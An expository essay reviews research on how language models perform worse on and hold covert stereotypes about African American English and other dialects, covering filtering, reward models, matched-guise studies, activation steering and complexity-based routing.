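A drop in performance is a fairness problem when it regularly gives one group worse service and they have no reasonable way to avoid it. Drops caused by dialect often fit this description, and drops caused by typos sometimes do. But a model can also process a message accurately and still associate its writer with laziness or low-status jobs, and improving its accuracy doesn't remove that problem.

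The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms by how they affect people. In a quality-of-service harm, a system works less well for some groups than for others. A representational harm stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, and an allocational harm denies its members jobs, housing, credit or other resources. A quality-of-service harm can lead to either of the other two. For example, if a hiring program misreads an application written in dialect, the applicant may not get the job.

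### Why a dialect gap may be unjust

The argument that a dialect gap is an injustice, and not only an engineering fault, has three premises: the gap affects an identifiable group, the text contains no error, and the service matters to its users. Models score lower on African American English (AAE) in almost every comparison, and each premise is true of AAE with some qualification.

The group is hard to identify because many African Americans don't speak AAE, and those who do don't use it all the time. People may also not be sure which variety they speak. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people before and after an experiment whether they used Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch that borrows words from migrants' languages. Of the 83, 21 gave inconsistent answers.

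However, the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary. It only needs one group to use the affected form more often than another. In the simplest case,

gap between groups = d × (a − b),

where d is the drop that the form causes, and a and b are the shares of each group's messages that contain it. If a form costs 8 points and appears in 50% of one group's messages and 5% of the other's, the groups' average scores differ by 8 × 0.45 = 3.6 points. This assumes that both groups ask equally hard questions.

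Some affected groups don't have a separate dialect. In *It's How You Ask*, Field (2026) tested requests for workplace documents with features more common in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Four models answered these requests with shorter, less sophisticated and less formal text. Names at the end of the request had no such effect, so a test that only swapped men's and women's names would have missed the difference.

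Performance can also differ by social class. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) labelled 95,000 lines of film dialogue by the speaker's class, ethnicity and regional variety. Language models, speech recognition and grammar correction all performed unequally across these groups. Scriptwriters presumably wrote most of those lines, so the results are weaker evidence about how real people talk.

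AAE text contains no error, but that alone doesn't determine whether the speaker or the developer should adapt. Expecting AAE speakers to use Standard American English (SAE) with a chatbot demands an effort that SAE speakers never have to make. Many AAE speakers can write SAE, but not all can do it equally well. The scarcity of dialect text explains why a performance gap arises, but it is a poor excuse if the developer offers the product to everyone and could narrow the gap at moderate cost.

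Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, adopt the view that a standard language differs from other conventions because institutions enforce it. They therefore see whether models should handle non-standard varieties as a mainly political question. They also describe a cost that accuracy scores don't measure. Unconventional spelling often takes more tokens and many companies charge by the token, so a dialect writer may pay more for an equally good answer.

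The harm from a performance drop depends on what the system is used for. A two-point drop in sorting film reviews harms hardly anyone, but the same drop in screening benefit claims could harm many people. The harm can also reach people who never use the system. Blodgett and O'Connor cite YouTube's automatic captions, which another researcher found to be less accurate for women. A search engine that relies on the captions would find women's videos less often, and viewers would lose access to what the women said.

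Blodgett and O'Connor measure unfairness by subtracting a program's accuracy on tweets aligned with African American neighbourhoods from its accuracy on white-aligned tweets, and mention the ratio of the two as an alternative. Neither number is a good target on its own, because a developer can shrink both by making the program worse for everyone, as happened with Gemma 3 after training on dialect text.

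### Can typos be unfair too?

Most typing slips don't raise the same issue, because nearly everyone makes them and most people can correct them. But people with dyslexia may misspell many more words than others and find the mistakes harder to notice. Suppose misspellings lower a model's score by 5 points, and they appear in 70% of messages from writers with dyslexia and 20% of other people's. By the formula above, the groups' scores would differ by 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would need error rates for both groups.

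The text in this case does contain errors, but the result still seems unfair. This suggests that the premise about errors is a proxy for whether the writer could reasonably have written differently. A hurried typist usually could, while a writer with dyslexia or someone still learning the language often could not.

There is some evidence that chatbots serve second-language writers worse, since chatbots in the FABLE benchmark gave worse answers to requests in simulated learner English. A typo test built from keyboard slips may miss this problem because it doesn't leave out articles or include other errors typical of learners.

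### Where does training favour standard English?

Developers can create a dialect gap without intending to, possibly through the filter they use to select text for pretraining. Filtering can remove as much as 90% of a raw web collection, according to Ziems and colleagues' survey, so which text the filter keeps has a large effect on what a model learns.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3. This classifier learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text, and it rates a page as high quality if it resembles the first group. They applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

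The filter's quality scores had little relation to how factual a news source was rated or whether a work had won a literary award. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Topic and length may therefore explain part of the difference between rich and poor areas. The comparison also didn't measure dialect, so it shows how a filter can favour some people's writing, but not how much AAE it removes.

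Bias can also come from human labels. Companies train classifiers to detect toxic comments using examples labelled by people. A labeller who doesn't know AAE may mark a friendly remark as offensive, and the classifier then learns to treat features of AAE as signs of toxicity. The best-known study of this problem is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by Sap and colleagues (2019), which Ziems and colleagues cite as evidence of prejudice against AAE speakers in content moderation. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the bias if the same kind of labeller also labelled the test data, because the classifier's errors will match the errors in the labels.

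The last stage is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues, *Rejected Dialects*, which found a preference for SAE in reward models. If a reward model scores a correct answer lower because it is in AAE, training will push the chat model towards SAE even though nobody chose that goal.

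### Misunderstanding the text and judging the writer

All these biases can lower a model's accuracy, but they can also affect what it associates with people who write in a dialect. To separate the two effects, researchers borrowed the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics. In the original experiments, listeners heard the same content in two languages or dialects and judged the speaker each time. Because the content was the same, any difference in the judgements must have come from how the person spoke.

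In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) applied this to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, and a set of unpaired tweets. One AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to different adjectives as the next word.

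For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Those three were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the answers were much more favourable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", while the adjectives they associated with AAE text were all negative.

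With the same method, the models associated AAE speakers less with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist or professor, and more with jobs such as cook or guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for SAE. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision about a person, though the percentages don't predict real sentences because no court would decide a case this way.

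Hofmann and colleagues also tested SAE text with added noise and Appalachian English. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against any departure from SAE adequately explained the results. This matters for how researchers classify dialect, because it means a model's reaction to AAE isn't simply its reaction to unusual text.

Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, gave more favourable answers when asked directly about African Americans than GPT-3, which had no such training, but its hidden associations with AAE weren't significantly different. The paper's discussion describes these associations as stronger in models trained on feedback, but the measured increase, from 0.153 to 0.187, could easily be chance.

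Those models are now old. A newer study by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open models the same sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah said they chose housing partly because landlords have a documented history of turning callers away for sounding Black.

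*Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) points out that comparing AAE with SAE can't show whether a model reacts to the speaker's race or to the dialect's low prestige. The Nigerian varieties address this weakness in earlier work because Nigerian Standard English is a formal variety whose users are mostly Black. If models treated its writers like SAE writers but rated Pidgin and AAE writers lower, prestige would be the likelier explanation.

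The university's article reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. It also mentions over half a million scored observations, but these come from only 260 groups of sentences, each scored repeatedly with different models, settings and adjectives. Because the study measured word probabilities, it doesn't show how often a model's final recommendation to a landlord would change.

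Other languages show similar patterns. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed this bias in decisions too. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it used the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named African Americans. A plausible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid open racism but not open prejudice against groups such as Bavarian speakers.

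A model can associate words with a social group without associating that group with negative traits. Oldenhof and colleagues found that models linked Straattaal words with people from migrant families, and that larger and newer models did so more strongly. Human participants made the same link, which partly reflects where the variety came from. A test needs adjectives such as "lazy" to detect prejudice against the speakers. Even an accurate association can do harm, though, if a hiring program uses it to guess an applicant's background.

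### Do models correct AAE without saying so?

Bias can also affect the text a model writes for its user. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this with 17,479 real AAE tweets and their SAE translations by Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers split each tweet into a beginning and a continuation and had six open models choose between the AAE and SAE continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

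All six models also assigned a higher probability to the SAE continuations, even after a beginning in AAE. The difference was largest for tweets with features such as negative concord ("ain't nobody"). But people wrote the AAE continuations and a language model wrote the SAE ones, and models tend to assign higher probabilities to machine-written text. Irregular spelling in the tweets would also lower the probability of the AAE continuations. Some of the difference may therefore be unrelated to dialect.

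The results for choosing a continuation were less uniform. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 picked SAE 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time. But on a smaller set of 2,000 tweets, Gemma 3 picked AAE only 42.9% of the time, so its preference seems to depend heavily on the sample. These results make silent correction likely, but they don't measure how often it happens when people ask for help with a text, because the models only chose between continuations and didn't edit anyone's writing.

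The researchers then tried to reduce the preference with activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it runs and needs no further training. They recorded these vectors for 7,000 tweets in both varieties and averaged the differences to get a direction from SAE to AAE. Next, they damaged the AAE words in the input and restored the vectors one layer at a time, to find the four layers that did most to make the model continue in AAE. In use, they change each vector in those layers as follows:

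h′ = h + β × w × v,

where h is the original vector, v is the direction for that layer, w is the layer's share of the effect and β sets the overall strength. The table shows how often each model chose the continuation that matched the beginning, for the original model, after fine-tuning on matching continuations, and with steering:

| Model | AAE, original | AAE, fine-tuned | AAE, steered | SAE, original | SAE, steered |
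|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 14B | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Steering raised the AAE figures by 18 to 24 points and hardly changed the SAE figures, so it didn't just make the models choose AAE everywhere. Scores on exam questions and school mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Even after steering, the models matched SAE far more reliably than AAE.

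Three AAE speakers also compared continuations generated by the steered and original models, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They found the steered version exaggerated in 5.1% of cases and the original in 35.2%. The three speakers belonged to the research team, so an independent panel would be a useful check.

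### Does routing send dialect speakers to weaker models?

To save money, an operator can estimate how hard each request is and send easy ones to a small model and hard ones to a large one. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) examined routers that use simple measures of difficulty, including text length. Two thresholds divided SAE texts into three equal groups, one each for a small, a medium and a large model.

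Koul compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with their corrected versions. The length-based router sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 cases (3.4%) and to a stronger one in 474 (1.3%). The effect was larger for 279 factual questions that a program had converted into AAE and Indian English using grammatical rules. In AAE, 68 questions went to a weaker model and 42 to a stronger one, and in Indian English, 101 went to a weaker model and 34 to a stronger one.

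This happens because these varieties often leave out short grammatical words. A question asking when a programme aired can drop the word "did", for example, and the router treats the shorter question as easier. Other measures of difficulty didn't have this effect consistently. Routing by a standard readability formula sent more learner sentences to stronger models than to weaker ones, because missing punctuation made the sentences look more complex.

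Koul then had all three models answer every version of the 279 questions:

| Model | SAE | AAE | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (small) | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (medium) | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus (large) | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude Opus lost 7.9 points of accuracy in AAE and 11.8 in Indian English, which raised its error rate by factors of 1.20 and 1.30. Only Claude on both varieties and the medium Llama on Indian English were significantly less accurate, although the paper's abstract says every model was. The study also used Claude Opus to check beforehand that the converted questions kept their meaning. If anything, this probably made Claude's drop look smaller, since the check removed versions that Claude had interpreted differently from the originals.

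Routing did not significantly reduce accuracy on the dialect questions. With the router, the models answered 43.0% of the AAE questions correctly. They would have answered 42.3% correctly if each question had gone to the same model as its SAE version. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Koul therefore attributes the accuracy gap to the models, not the router.

However, the test was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The paper presents 43.0% and 42.3% as results for the questions that moved to a weaker model, but they only make sense as shares of all 279 questions (120 and 118 correct answers). Questions that moved to a stronger model would then partly offset those that moved to a weaker one. Among the AAE questions, 26 more moved down than up. Moving one level changes accuracy by about 17 points on average, so the expected loss is only about 4 questions, or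 1.5 points, which a test of this size can't reliably detect. Koul also notes that the questions were short and similar in length, so requests that vary more might show a larger effect.

### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

Few people would defend silent correction or unequal routing, but people disagree about which variety a model should reply in. Some argue that speakers of other varieties should get answers in their own, as SAE speakers do, and that always replying in SAE reinforces the idea that it is the only proper way to write. Others reply that a chatbot belongs to no community and that its imitation of a community's dialect can be inaccurate or insulting.

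The evidence on imitation supports the second side's worry. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* had three models from 2024 play African Americans telling their life stories in an interview. GPT-4o-mini used negative concord 23 times per 10,000 sentences, compared with 515 in real interviews with AAE speakers. In a sample of ten stories per data set, the narrators often had absent fathers, grew up among gangs and drug dealers, and escaped through basketball or the army. Some stories also expressed pride in Black history and in AAE.

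The prompt named the speaker's race and asked for a life story, which invites stereotypes more than an ordinary question does. When the models wrote short tweets in AAE, the topics were mostly unproblematic. The researchers didn't compare the themes with those in stories by narrators of other races, so they can't show how much of the hardship was specific to African Americans. Even so, a model that has learned a dialect mainly through stereotypes is poorly suited to using it with the public.

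Separating the user's own text from the model's reply resolves much of the dispute. When someone asks for help with a poem or a message in AAE, changing it to SAE replaces their voice, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A reply is different because it is the model's own text. Some AAE speakers gave lower ratings to chatbots that used more AAE, and in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* Black Americans wanted to choose when a model used it.

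Matching the user's style automatically could also lower the quality of the result. Field's experiments concern workplace documents, where the writer may not want a less formal answer. Asking users which variety they want avoids this problem, but this only helps if the model can write that variety well. Steering might help, but it uses a single direction for all of AAE, which varies by region. The three speakers who judged the results came from the West Coast, the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, with none from the South.
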